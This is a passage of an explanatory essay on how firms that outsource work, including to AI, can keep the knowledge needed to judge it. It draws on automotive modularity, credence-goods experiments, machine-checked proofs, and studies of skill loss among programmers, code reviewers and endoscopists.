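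Then carmakers added electronic controls. An oxygen sensor in the exhaust now sends a signal to a computer, whose software adjusts how much fuel the injectors deliver. This changes the exhaust that reaches the converter. A three-way converter, which removes three kinds of pollutant, works well only when the engine burns air and fuel in nearly the right proportion. Its performance therefore depends on the sensor, the software and the injectors, and the software has to suit the converter.

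Suppose a car with this system fails an emissions test. The converter may be faulty, the sensor may respond too slowly, or the software may correct the mixture too much. Each supplier could show that its part met its specification. To find the cause, or to have written better specifications, the carmaker's engineers need to know how a converter responds when the mixture changes. So they need component knowledge to understand a link between parts.

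Here the two kinds of knowledge become harder to separate. Engineers can remember an old link between parts without understanding the parts themselves, as the designers of the steel bonnet did, but they can hardly work out a new link that way. Fiat's director of vehicle integration made much the same point to Becker and Zirpoli in 2006.

Brusoni, Prencipe and Pavitt argued in 2001 that firms that combine other companies' parts need to "know more than they make", because the technologies in a product develop at different speeds and affect one another unpredictably. In Colfer and Baldwin's review, 20 studies described firms that kept this broader knowledge, and all of those firms did well. But Colfer and Baldwin point out that researchers like to study successful companies, so firms that kept broad knowledge and failed may be missing from the sample.

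Ten other studies in the review described failures. Firms, alone or with their suppliers, divided up the work as though the product were modular, then discovered unexpected links between the parts. They dealt with each one as it came up, and their performance suffered. These cases fit the argument well, although researchers looking back at a failed project may find it easy to blame a missed link.

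### Products that really are modular

A defender of systems integration can reply that all this concerns integral products such as cars and aircraft, and that some products are modular. Cabigiosu, Camuffo and Zirpoli name electronics and bicycles as industries with highly modular components in *Modularity, interfaces definition and the integration of external sources of innovation*. If an interface specifies everything about a part that affects the rest of the product, a buyer loses little by not knowing what is inside. It would be wasteful to employ engineers who could design every part.

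This reply seems right but incomplete. The buyer need never have had the component knowledge used to make the product modular. Designers have to learn how the parts affect each other before they can remove those effects or write rules to control them, but a firm that assembles computers can use standards that other people worked out.

A firm that tries to make its own product modular has a harder task. Colfer and Baldwin describe how Ford and other carmakers tried in the 1990s and early 2000s to hand the design and testing of whole modules to suppliers. They cite research by John Paul MacDuffie in which Ford moved fast and failed, while Hyundai moved more slowly and seemed to be succeeding. Hyundai's engineers would have had more time to find the links between modules, but the two companies differ in too many ways for the comparison to prove much.

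A modular product can also become integral. Bicycle makers used to combine parts from different specialists into a drive train, the system that carries power from the pedals to the wheel. Then the Japanese company Shimano introduced a better, integrated drive train. Demand for the separate parts disappeared, and the specialists left the business. Becker and Zirpoli describe something similar at carmakers that outsourced electronic hardware as a separate module in the 1990s. This seemed to work until electronics spread through later models.

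Even a carmaker may manage without knowing much about a component if it admits how little it knows. Cabigiosu and colleagues compared two projects in which the same supplier, Denso Thermal Systems, developed air conditioning for competing vans from European carmakers. Both projects began in 2003 and involved similar technology. Air conditioning is one of the more modular systems in a car.

One carmaker knew a lot about air conditioning. It fixed all 18 interfaces between the system and the rest of the van at the start and did not change them. The other carmaker knew much less and let Denso and other suppliers propose changes as the work went on. Of its 23 interfaces, 12 scored 3 or lower on a five-point scale of stability, where 5 meant fixed from the start. Both projects met their targets for time, cost and quality, although the first carmaker had set more ambitious technical requirements.

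Denso's managers also mentioned a third carmaker, which had insisted on fixing all the interfaces without knowing enough to do it well. Unexpected conflicts forced changes, Denso had to redesign much of its work, and the project ran late and over budget.

If these accounts are right, the third carmaker's mistake was to follow the modular method without the knowledge it requires. The carmaker that left its interfaces open avoided this, but it had to rely on Denso to tell it how the system would behave in the van and spend a lot of time exchanging information. The more knowledgeable carmaker fixed its interfaces and still needed such exchanges, so Denso stationed two engineers nearby to meet it daily. Sanchez and Mahoney's argument implies less contact than this.

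Cabigiosu and colleagues interviewed only Denso's managers, who could compare their customers but may not have known everything that happened inside those companies. The third carmaker appears only in a brief anecdote. Still, the comparison is useful because the part was so similar in the two main projects. It suggests that how a buyer should manage a project depends on what the buyer knows, and that ignorance does the most damage when the buyer doesn't allow for it.

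### How a firm could tell which case it is in

A firm considering giving up component knowledge needs to know whether its product is modular enough to do without it. The engineers who could best judge this may already have left. But the firm can look for several signs of modularity without knowing how the part works inside.

A buyer's own project records are a good place to start. Cabigiosu and colleagues listed every part of the van that the air conditioning touched, and recorded whether each part and the air conditioning exchanged energy, material or information or simply had to fit together. Then they scored how stable each interface had been. A buyer could do the same for past projects. If the interfaces kept changing, the part probably depends on its neighbours in ways that nobody has written down.

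Stable interfaces are harder to interpret. The same kind of air-conditioning system had stable interfaces with one carmaker and unstable ones with another, so the scores partly reflect what the buyer knew. If a carmaker's interfaces were stable because its engineers understood air conditioning, the interfaces might not stay stable once those engineers left. The buyer should also check for late redesigns after it finalized the interfaces, which would suggest that it was more like the third carmaker.

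A firm can also measure how far changes spread. MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak compared pairs of similar software products and found that the effects of changing one component could spread up to eight times as far in one product as in the other. A manufacturer could get a rougher measure by counting how often a change to one supplier's part had forced another supplier to change theirs.

The most direct test is to swap the part for one from a different supplier and measure the whole product again. The carmaker that knew air conditioning well could use different suppliers' systems interchangeably on the same vehicle platform. The test has to cover more than fit because, as MIT Sloan Management Review notes in its article on Fiat, modular design can take care of physical integration without settling the trade-offs in performance. For example, a half shaft from a new supplier might bolt on perfectly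 but make the car vibrate. The firm also needs a second supplier, and it learns only about the qualities it measures.

These tests all describe the product as it has been. Before oxygen sensors, a carmaker could have swapped one catalytic converter for another, found that nothing else needed to change, and correctly concluded that it did not need to know much about them. To learn when that might change, it could have asked its suppliers whether they were about to use a new technology, much as Takeishi did. But the change came from the sensors and software around the converter, so the carmaker would have needed to ask about those parts too, and to have someone who could see what the answers meant for the converter.

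## What can stand in for a buyer's own expertise?

A carmaker that can no longer judge a part is in much the same position as a driver at a garage, who cannot tell whether the car needed a new clutch, and perhaps not even whether the mechanic fitted one. Economists call a good or service a credence good if the buyer cannot establish its quality, or whether it was needed, even after receiving it. People buy repairs, medical treatment and software every day without being able to judge them, so they must be relying on something other than their own expertise.

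### How sellers exploit buyers who cannot judge

Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the term "credence good" in 1973 for a good that buyers may learn little about even by using it. Economists already distinguished goods that buyers can inspect before paying, such as clothes, from goods whose quality they discover through use, such as wine. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) separates two cases. A driver whose car runs again knows that the repair worked, but not whether a cheaper one would have worked too. A shopper who wants tuna from dolphin-friendly boats knows what to ask for, but can't tell whether the tin contains it. A carmaker buying half shafts can face both problems, since it may not know whether the car needs such expensive joints or how long they will last.

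Dulleck and Kerschbamer's 2006 review of the subject and a later study by Dulleck and colleagues both examine the driver's case, in which the seller both diagnoses the problem and sells the repair. A dishonest mechanic can replace parts the car did not need (overtreatment), do too little to fix it (undertreatment), or do a small repair and charge for a bigger one (overcharging). One American government survey estimated that more than half of car repairs were unnecessary.

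### Four safeguards in a laboratory

Dulleck and colleagues tested what protects buyers in an experiment with 936 students. Each group of four buyers and four sellers played 16 rounds. In terms of car repair, each buyer's car was equally likely to have a minor or a serious fault, and the buyer did not know which. The seller posted one price for a cheap repair and another for an expensive one, and the buyer decided whether to trade. The seller then learned what the fault was, chose a repair and charged for it.

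The cheap repair cost the seller 2 points and fixed only minor faults. The expensive one cost 6 points and fixed both minor and major faults. A repair that worked was worth 10 points to the buyer, and one that failed was worth nothing. Anyone who did not trade in a round received 1.6 points.

With no safeguards, a selfish seller always does the cheap repair and charges the higher price. The cheap repair works half the time, so it is worth 5 points to the buyer on average. Prices are whole numbers and each side gets 1.6 points if they don't trade, so a buyer who foresees this will pay at most 3. The seller would then make a profit of only 1, so in theory nobody trades.

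Dulleck and colleagues tested every combination of four safeguards. Liability required the seller to provide a repair that fixed the fault. Verifiability required the seller to charge for the repair actually provided, although the buyer still did not know whether it was the right one. Reputation let buyers recognise sellers they had dealt with before, and competition let them choose among all four sellers after seeing their prices. The table shows the share of the possible gains from trade that participants achieved.

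| | No reputation or competition | Reputation | Competition | Reputation and competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No liability or verifiability** | 18% | 27% | 13% | 14% |
| **Verifiability** | 16% | 30% | 34% | 46% |
| **Liability** | 84% | 72% | 92% | 96% |
| **Liability and verifiability** | 81% | 71% | 88% | 93% |

Liability made by far the biggest difference. Buyers paid more under liability (7.77 points on average instead of 7.08), but their profits roughly doubled, from 1.00 to 2.12. Without liability, they would have earned more by refusing every offer.

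Theory had predicted that verifiability would work just as well, because sellers would set prices such as 6 and 10, which earn them 4 points on either repair and leave them no reason to cheat. Only about 4% of their offers had equal margins. The most common prices were 6 and 8, which earn 4 points on the cheap repair but only 2 on the expensive one. An accurate bill doesn't help much at these prices, because the seller earns more by doing too little. Sellers did the cheap repair for 60% of serious faults. A buyer could spot the problem by comparing the seller's margins, but would have to know what each repair costs the seller, which is part of component knowledge.

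Competition lowered prices by about two points and brought many more buyers into the market, but it did not reliably stop sellers from doing too little. Reputation had little effect, but buyers in the experiment had few chances to learn which sellers cheated. Without competition, a buyer met each seller about four times and could detect cheating only when the fault was serious, which was the case in about two of those meetings.

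Liability is weaker outside the laboratory than in this experiment, where the rules made it impossible to provide an inadequate repair. Buyers therefore never had to notice a fault, prove who was responsible for it or go to court.

### Acceptance tests

An acceptance test is a check that a delivery must pass before the buyer pays. It catches the faults the buyer thought to test for, and the buyer can often run it without knowing how the product works inside.

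Automated testing misses violations of rules that nobody wrote down. Programmers call these faults logic bugs, and the AI company Anthropic, in *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026), reports that they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. A crash is a fault in almost any program, so a tool can look for crashes without information about the program's purpose. But a payroll program that keeps paying people after they have left the firm runs without crashing. To catch this bug, whoever writes the tests has to know that the payments should stop.

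### Rival bids

Competing bids protect a buyer mainly from paying too much. Palm and Whitney interviewed 30 people from design consultancies and their clients, and both sides agreed that clients often pushed too hard on price. One former project manager would get an estimate that seemed realistic, and then the client's management would demand 20% off.

Consultancies already compete for most jobs, so their prices rarely contain padding. To lower a price, they cut rounds of design, prototypes or tests. The client then pays less for what looks like the same project but carries more risk. The proposal may well list the work that remains, but one engineering director suspected that some clients turned straight to the price on the last page.

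A buyer learns more from bids by comparing their contents. If one bidder plans three prototypes and another plans one, the buyer can ask both why. The buyer must know enough to follow the answers and recognise which tests are essential. It also needs to discount some of the bidders' confidence, since former consultants told Palm and Whitney that their firms had sometimes overstated the chances of success.

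### Second opinions

An independent reviewer doesn't sell repairs, so they have less reason to exaggerate or hide a fault. Dulleck and colleagues cite a study of Japan, where doctors often sell the drugs they prescribe, which found that prescriptions responded to the profit margin on each drug.

Even honest reviewers miss things. Suppose a design has 100 defects and the first reviewer catches 80 of them. A second reviewer who also catches 80%, independently of the first, will find 16 of the remaining 20, so 4% of the defects get through. "Independently" means that the second reviewer is as likely to catch a defect the first one missed as any other. This is unlikely if both learned the work in the same place or use the same checklist. If the second reviewer catches only 30% of what the first missed, or 6 of the 20, then 14% of the defects get through.

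The problem would not show up in the reviewers' individual records, because the second reviewer could still catch 80 defects, 74 from the first reviewer's list and 6 others.

Comparing the two lists can even make the buyer overconfident. A common way to estimate the total number of defects is to multiply the lengths of the lists and divide by the number of defects that appear on both. Independent reviewers would have 64 in common, which gives

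80 × 80 / 64 = 100,

the right answer. The reviewers with similar blind spots have 74 in common, which gives

80 × 80 / 74 ≈ 86.5.

Together they have found 86 different defects, so the buyer would conclude that the design has perhaps one more. It has 14.

A weaker reviewer with different blind spots would be a better choice. Someone who catches only half of all defects, but independently of the first reviewer, leaves 10 defects instead of 14. For a half shaft, the buyer might pair a designer with a mechanic who replaces broken ones. To choose such a pair, whether of people or AI systems, the buyer has to know something about what mistakes each kind of reviewer makes. If the reviewers disagree, the buyer still has to decide which one to believe.

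### Warranties and liability

A warranty makes the supplier pay for faults, so the supplier has a reason to prevent even those the buyer could never have found. Comparing warranty prices can also help a buyer without expertise judge quality before the purchase, because a supplier that expects its joints to fail after three years will charge a lot for a five-year warranty.

Warranties work best for faults that appear before the warranty expires and clearly belong to one supplier. When a fault comes from how parts interact, as in the catalytic converter example, no single supplier is clearly to blame. If the specification was wrong, the supplier that followed it may owe nothing. Compensation is also a poor remedy for failed brakes, and a small supplier may be unable to pay it. To make a claim, the buyer has to trace the fault to its cause, and airline pilots found identifying the cause of a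 problem much harder than noticing that something was wrong.

A guarantee that the product will work also doesn't stop sellers from overcharging. In the experiment, when sellers were liable but buyers could not see which repair they had received, sellers overcharged for 75% of the cheap repairs.

### Reputation

Reputation helps most when buyers eventually learn the quality of what they bought. In earlier experiments by Huck, Lünser and Tyran, cited by Dulleck and colleagues, buyers learned the quality afterwards, and reputation improved what sellers provided.

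Past customers of a credence good can praise only what they could see, such as punctuality and clear presentations. Firms also have little experience of their own. Palm and Whitney point out that most employees of client firms see only a handful of outsourced design projects in their careers, while a consultancy sees that many every few months. A buyer relying on reputation therefore needs to know which customers could judge the work, and whether the people who did the work are still at the supplier.

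### Hiring people who recently did the work

A firm can also hire someone with the expertise it has lost. Someone who recently designed half shafts can write the tests, read the bids and tell which reviewer is right, so one good hire improves most of the other safeguards.

Doctors' own medical care offers some evidence that this kind of knowledge protects buyers. Dulleck and colleagues mention a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family to have one of seven major operations. Doctors may be healthier or more wary of surgery, but surgeons may also be less inclined to recommend an unnecessary operation to someone who would recognise it as one.

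In Palm and Whitney's interviews, consultants considered a client's lack of technical knowledge a moderate risk to a project, and clients considered it a minor one. Both groups worried more about clients with little experience of buying design services or managing product development. This supports Fine and Whitney's idea of a general skill. But clients without technical knowledge are the least likely to notice problems that such knowledge would reveal, and the consultants, who could compare many clients, took the risk more seriously.

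A new employee's knowledge starts to go out of date on the first day, as Collins's did when he stopped meeting physicists. Someone hired from the supplier may also share its blind spots, like the second reviewer who catches only 30%. A firm with no engineers of its own has trouble telling a good candidate from a plausible one, so it should hire before its last designers leave. Otherwise it may have to relearn by doing some of the work, as Fiat did with its template cars.

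### Proofs that a computer can check

For mathematics and some software, a buyer can ask for a proof that a computer can check. This is the strongest case of judging work without being able to do it. The supplier writes a statement and its proof in a formal language, and a program such as Lean checks that each step follows from the ones before it. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that it does not matter if an AI system sometimes produces nonsense while writing a proof, because the checker will reject it. The checker is a small program that people can examine closely.

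Fermat's Last Theorem is a nearly ideal example of a result that people can understand without being able to check the proof themselves. It states that no positive integers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof was 129 pages long and took months to verify. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's AI model Claude wrote a 13-million-line Lean proof in 11 days. That is far too long for a person to check by reading, but anyone who remembers school algebra can understand what it proves.

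The disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture shows how far experts now trust such checks. The conjecture concerns polytopes, which are flat-sided shapes in any number of dimensions. A polytope's diameter is the largest number of edges needed to get from one corner to another by the shortest route. A cube has a diameter of 3. In 1957 Warren Hirsch proposed that the diameter never exceeds the number of faces minus the number of dimensions, which for a cube is 6 − 3 = 3. Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010, but it exceeded the limit by only 5%. This left open the polynomial version, which says only that the diameter stays below some polynomial in the same two numbers.

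In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, Kalai (2026) recalls running a group project in 2010 that tried to settle the conjecture. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released a disproof by one of its models, verified with the proof checker Lean. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, the optimisation researcher Huiberts writes of believing the result without having looked at the proof, because it came with a Lean certificate.

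### A correct proof of the wrong statement

A buyer can know that a statement is true without knowing whether it was the right statement to ask for. The Hirsch question matters partly because of the simplex method, a standard way to solve planning problems such as how to use a factory's machines most profitably. In its textbook form, the method moves along the edges of a polytope from corner to corner. If even the shortest route can be extremely long, this form of the method cannot always be fast.

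Huiberts explains why the disproof gives a manager no reason to expect the firm's planning software to slow down. The smallest polytope in the disproof has so many dimensions that writing out the number would take about ten billion billion digits (a figure she got from an AI model). Real software also does not walk strictly from corner to corner. One of its tricks is to alter the problem's limits slightly, and Huiberts and her colleagues had already proved that a version of the method that does this runs in polynomial time. The disproof is about a different algorithm from the one the software runs, and it took someone who knows the software to see that.

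In October 2026, Anthropic and a company called Theorem published *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, which describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. The project began with fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether any make it crash. Such tests can't cover every input, because trying all the possible inputs of just eight bytes, at a billion a second, would take almost 600 years. Claude's proofs cover every input up to 64 megabytes.

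OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the project also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. Ordinary tests could not have given a buyer such strong assurance.

The guarantee is still narrow. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs cover 239 entry points to the libraries, on a mathematical model of one type of chip and operating system. They establish that the program finishes without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. A library that misreads a date and carries on could still meet this standard. The proofs take their specifications from the fuzz tests, so they check the same properties far more thoroughly but add no new ones.

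Claude went further with the Linux kernel's version of zlib, which compresses data, and proved that it follows the published standard for its format. This was possible because experts had already written down the correct behaviour. Most software has no such document, and Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing what to specify and which assumptions to make. Their company sells help with this, but Kleppmann, who was enthusiastic about AI-written proofs, expected the same shift.

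Buyers also have to check which claims the proof covers. In December 2026, OpenAI released six papers about spaces that have the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted a proof that one such space exists. The papers also state that there are infinitely many, so someone who heard only that the work had passed Lean could easily think the check covered more than it did.

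A buyer who can't write a proof can still test a specification by inventing obviously wrong work and checking whether it passes. Suppose a firm orders a program to sort a list of customers and specifies only that the output must be in alphabetical order. A program that deletes every name and returns an empty list meets this specification, and a computer could verify a proof that it does. The firm should also have required the output to contain the same names as the input. But someone has to think of the empty list, and a person who has written sorting programs or had to recover a lost customer list is more likely to do so.

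## Do people who hand work to AI keep the ability to check it?

AI now writes much of the code that programmers used to write, and does parts of other skilled jobs. Experienced workers might lose skills they no longer practise, as airline pilots may have done with navigation, and new workers might never gain them. A few studies have measured one of these effects. Many more have asked people what they think is happening to their skills, which is weaker evidence because people often judge their own skill poorly.

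### Learning a library with and without AI

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial of what people learn when AI helps them program. According to Anthropic, which published the results, the participants were 52 software engineers, most of them junior. They had used Python at least weekly for over a year but did not know Trio, a Python library for programs that handle several tasks at once. They had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio. One group worked by hand, and the other had an AI assistant that could produce the correct code on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. They knew about the quiz in advance, but the researchers had encouraged them to work quickly.

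The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz, and the group without AI averaged 67%. The gap was widest on debugging questions, which tested whether people could find and explain errors in code. The AI group also did worse at reading code and understanding the ideas behind the library. A reviewer needs all of these skills. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that may be due to chance. Anthropic suspects that the group without AI learned more about debugging because it ran into more errors and had to fix them.

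The researchers also watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| How they used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
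| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Started with questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Had it debug or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69%, slightly more than the group without AI, while the other 12 averaged about 33%. The people who relied on the AI for checking learned the least and took the longest. But these groups are tiny, and people chose their own way of working, so those who asked good questions may already have been more curious or more able. Anthropic does not claim that the way people used the AI caused the difference.

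A much larger study suggests the same. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025 and linked them to the entry lists of two in-person competitions that ban AI. The results were consistent with the competitions admitting people who used AI alongside practice and excluding those who used it instead of practice. Both groups can produce the same work with AI's help, so a manager who sees only the finished code cannot tell who would notice a fault in it.

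Nobody in Shen and Tamkin's trial knew Trio at the start, so it measured failure to gain a skill rather than loss of one. In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, Goedecke questions some readers' conclusion that the trial proves AI makes people slower and dumber. It does not prove this, because the AI group was no slower, and a quiz taken minutes after a first attempt cannot show what the same people would know after a year of using Trio. The trial also had no group helped by a human colleague. People who let a colleague write their code might have done just as badly, in which case the result would apply to any kind of delegation.

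### Endoscopists working without their AI

To find out whether people lose a skill, researchers need to test experienced workers. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues studied experienced endoscopists, doctors who pass a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the doctor's screen.

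*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, describes a study at four Polish centres that introduced an AI system. The researchers compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without the system in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 experienced endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients, or roughly two more patients per doctor.

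If the decline is real, these doctors did worse at something they had been able to do. Critics doubt that the study shows this, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects their objections. The patients in the before and after groups differed in ways that affect how many adenomas a doctor finds. The study did not report how long the doctors spent looking. The number of adenomas per colonoscopy and the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly, though one would expect both to fall if the doctors had become less skilled. An earlier randomised trial also found that this type of AI did not improve detection, which makes it harder to see why doctors would come to depend on it.

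Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, found no lasting loss of skill. They followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before they had AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant difference between the first and last periods, so these doctors did not clearly learn from the AI either.

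The Norwegian result offers only limited reassurance. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error allows a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. The AI had not improved their detection, so they may never have relied on it, in which case they kept using their own skill and were unlikely to lose it.

The two studies also differed in timing, because the Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once the AI is gone. That would fit a change of habit better than a loss of skill, since doctors used to seeing marks on the screen may search less carefully without them. An organisation whose AI suddenly fails after daily use would be in the same position as the Polish doctors.

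### Reviewers and AI-written code

Neither study tested people on reviewing somebody else's work. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, found no evidence from medicine, aviation or the other fields they looked at that isolates whether less practice makes people worse at detecting errors later. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) describes an experiment that does test reviewing. It tracked the eyes of 32 people as they reviewed code that was either labelled as AI-written or unlabelled. They gave the labelled code the same scrutiny but spent more time on it. A label can affect how much people trust code, but the experiment lasted only one session, so it cannot show what happens to reviewers over months.

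Records from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, cover a longer period. Programmers there propose changes as pull requests, which others can review before the changes become part of the program. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments on particular lines of code fell from 1.01 per review in people's earliest reviews to 0.79 in their latest.

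In the same projects, approval of pull requests written by people fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues think the reviewers most likely approved more of the AI-written code because they got used to it and inspected it less. But the researchers did not measure the code's quality, and all four agents they compared received updates that year, so the reviewers may have been right to approve more.

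Yu and colleagues rely partly on the finding that people whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most. That is weak evidence of carelessness, because a reviewer has less to say about good code. Comments are also a crude measure of effort. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), a follow-up study, found that half of the comments were 11 words or shorter.

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that in mid-2025 more than half of accepted agent-written pull requests had received no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for human-written code. They present this as conflicting with Yu and colleagues' result, but both could be true if people now review more of the AI's changes and look at each one less closely. For about 40% of agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the change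 was the one who had asked the agent for it. None of these figures measures how many faults reviewers missed.

### What Anthropic's engineers reported

In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers about working with its AI model Claude, and interviewed 53 of them. They said they used Claude in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier. Some worried about what Anthropic calls the "paradox of supervision". Using Claude well means supervising it, and supervising it takes the coding skills that people may lose by using it.

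According to one engineer, someone who tracks down a hard bug alone learns how the system works by reading a lot of code and documentation that turns out to be unrelated to the bug. Claude often goes straight to the problem, so an engineer who uses it no longer picks up that knowledge. A security engineer described a case in which Claude proposed a solution that was "really smart in the dangerous way", and said only someone with experience would have seen what was wrong with it.

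Other staff were not worried. One thought they had learned faster because Claude let them explore ideas more quickly. Another admitted losing skills they no longer needed, but believed those skills could come back. Fiat did recover lost design skills, but it took years and depended on people elsewhere who still had them.

These answers were not anonymous, and the people who replied may have been unusually keen on Claude or unusually worried about it. Anthropic also had records of 200,000 coding sessions. Between February and August 2025, the longest run of actions Claude took without human input rose from 9.8 to 21.2 on average, and human messages per session fell from 6.2 to 4.1. People were steering Claude less, but we can't tell from the records whether they had become worse at judging its work.

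Developers elsewhere report some of the same changes. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), they said that with AI they reviewed fewer pull requests, stepped through code with a debugger less often, and more often lost track of what their code was supposed to do. They reported finding and fixing bugs about as often as before. In *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development*, Jahan, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 137 software professionals in Bangladesh. They found that 89.8% said they regularly verified AI-written code, and 73.0% agreed that AI may harm collaboration, learning or skill growth. Both answers can be true, because someone can verify code regularly and still be getting worse at it.

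The worry about beginners is harder to dismiss. A programmer quoted in *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026) called it a "Catch-22" because using AI well takes experience, and experienced engineers got theirs by working without it. Baltes and colleagues collected 1,154 online posts by searching for "AI slop", so they were bound to find complaints. But Shen and Tamkin's trial gives this complaint some support.

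### When review becomes the bottleneck

Even a skilled reviewer needs time, and AI produces code faster than people can read it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed developers at one firm for 28 months, from before most of them used AI until AI wrote most of their code. The firm had told them to double their output. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) describes research on such a mandate, under which the amount of code to review grew as fast as the output and AI largely replaced human reviewers.

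Newman and colleagues surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company and interviewed 24. Among those who compared their work before and after AI, 56% found it harder to keep up with reviews and 22% found it easier. Forty-seven per cent said their reviews were less thorough than they wanted more often than before, and 19% said this happened less often. One interviewee said of colleagues in a rush that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Another described an AI-written change that fixed one problem but broke the way nearly everyone viewed their email, which the team noticed only after accepting the change.

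Hasty reviews could also make later reviews worse. Agarwal and colleagues developed a theory of how this happens from 3,100 blog posts, articles and online discussions, using AI to sort the material. In their account, a reviewer with too much to read starts to skim. Someone who skims learns less about the program and gets less practice at finding faults, so the next review is harder. Junior programmers also get less useful criticism of their own code, so they take longer to become reviewers. Each step is plausible, but the theory is based on what practitioners believe, and Agarwal and colleagues offer it for others to test.

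In Newman and colleagues' survey, 71% said their reviews had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. Stolze and Strässle (2026), in *When Review Alone No Longer Scales*, heard something similar from five practitioners. One described AI-written code as "functionally correct, but nobody understands why". Another estimated that two-thirds of the time now went into refining the specification.

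Fiat's managers had much the same plan when they kept the architecture of the car and left the parts to suppliers. The plan may work better in software, where a program can run thousands of tests on a change in minutes. But Agarwal and colleagues expect people who review only design and intent to understand less and less of the code, even if they review carefully. The email fault came from a local fix that had an effect elsewhere, and a reviewer would have needed to know both the code and the rest of the product to predict that effect.

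The surveys may also have come too early to detect much loss. Only 8% of Newman and colleagues' respondents had never reviewed code before AI began writing it. Most of the others had years of experience writing and reading code by hand, just as Fiat's engineers had design experience when the company first began to outsource.

### Reasons to expect less loss

Reviewing is a form of practice. Some of the programmers in Agarwal and colleagues' sources said that looking for subtle bugs in AI-written code had made them better at spotting such bugs. A reviewer who reads more code than before, from more parts of a program, could know the program better than someone who spends months writing one part of it. But improving through review depends on learning which judgements were wrong. If a missed fault is discovered a year later and somebody else fixes it, the reviewer learns nothing from it.

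AI can also explain the code it writes. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 79% of those asked about their use of AI in reviewing said they used it to understand a pull request or guide their review. In the Trio trial, the people who asked for explanations did about as well as those who worked without AI. But an AI system that has misunderstood the task may clearly explain the wrong solution. A buyer has the same problem when all its engineers learned about a part from its supplier. Another AI system might catch the mistake, and experiments on assisted judges test how much such help improves their judgments.

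People may learn things from AI that they would not have learned otherwise. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026), a survey of 331 developers at Microsoft, found that 36.9% described doing work that had been beyond their reach. Some also wrote down standards and background knowledge for the AI to follow. New colleagues could not have read this knowledge before, because it existed only in the developers' heads.

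Some of the skills people are losing may no longer matter for judging work. An Anthropic engineer was glad to have learned how to build linked lists, a basic way of storing data, but modern programming languages take care of them. Most programmers never read the machine code their programs turn into, and they can still tell whether a program works. They can ignore the machine code because the software that produces it is extremely reliable. AI-written code is not yet that reliable, so somebody still needs to be able to read it.

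### Keeping people in practice

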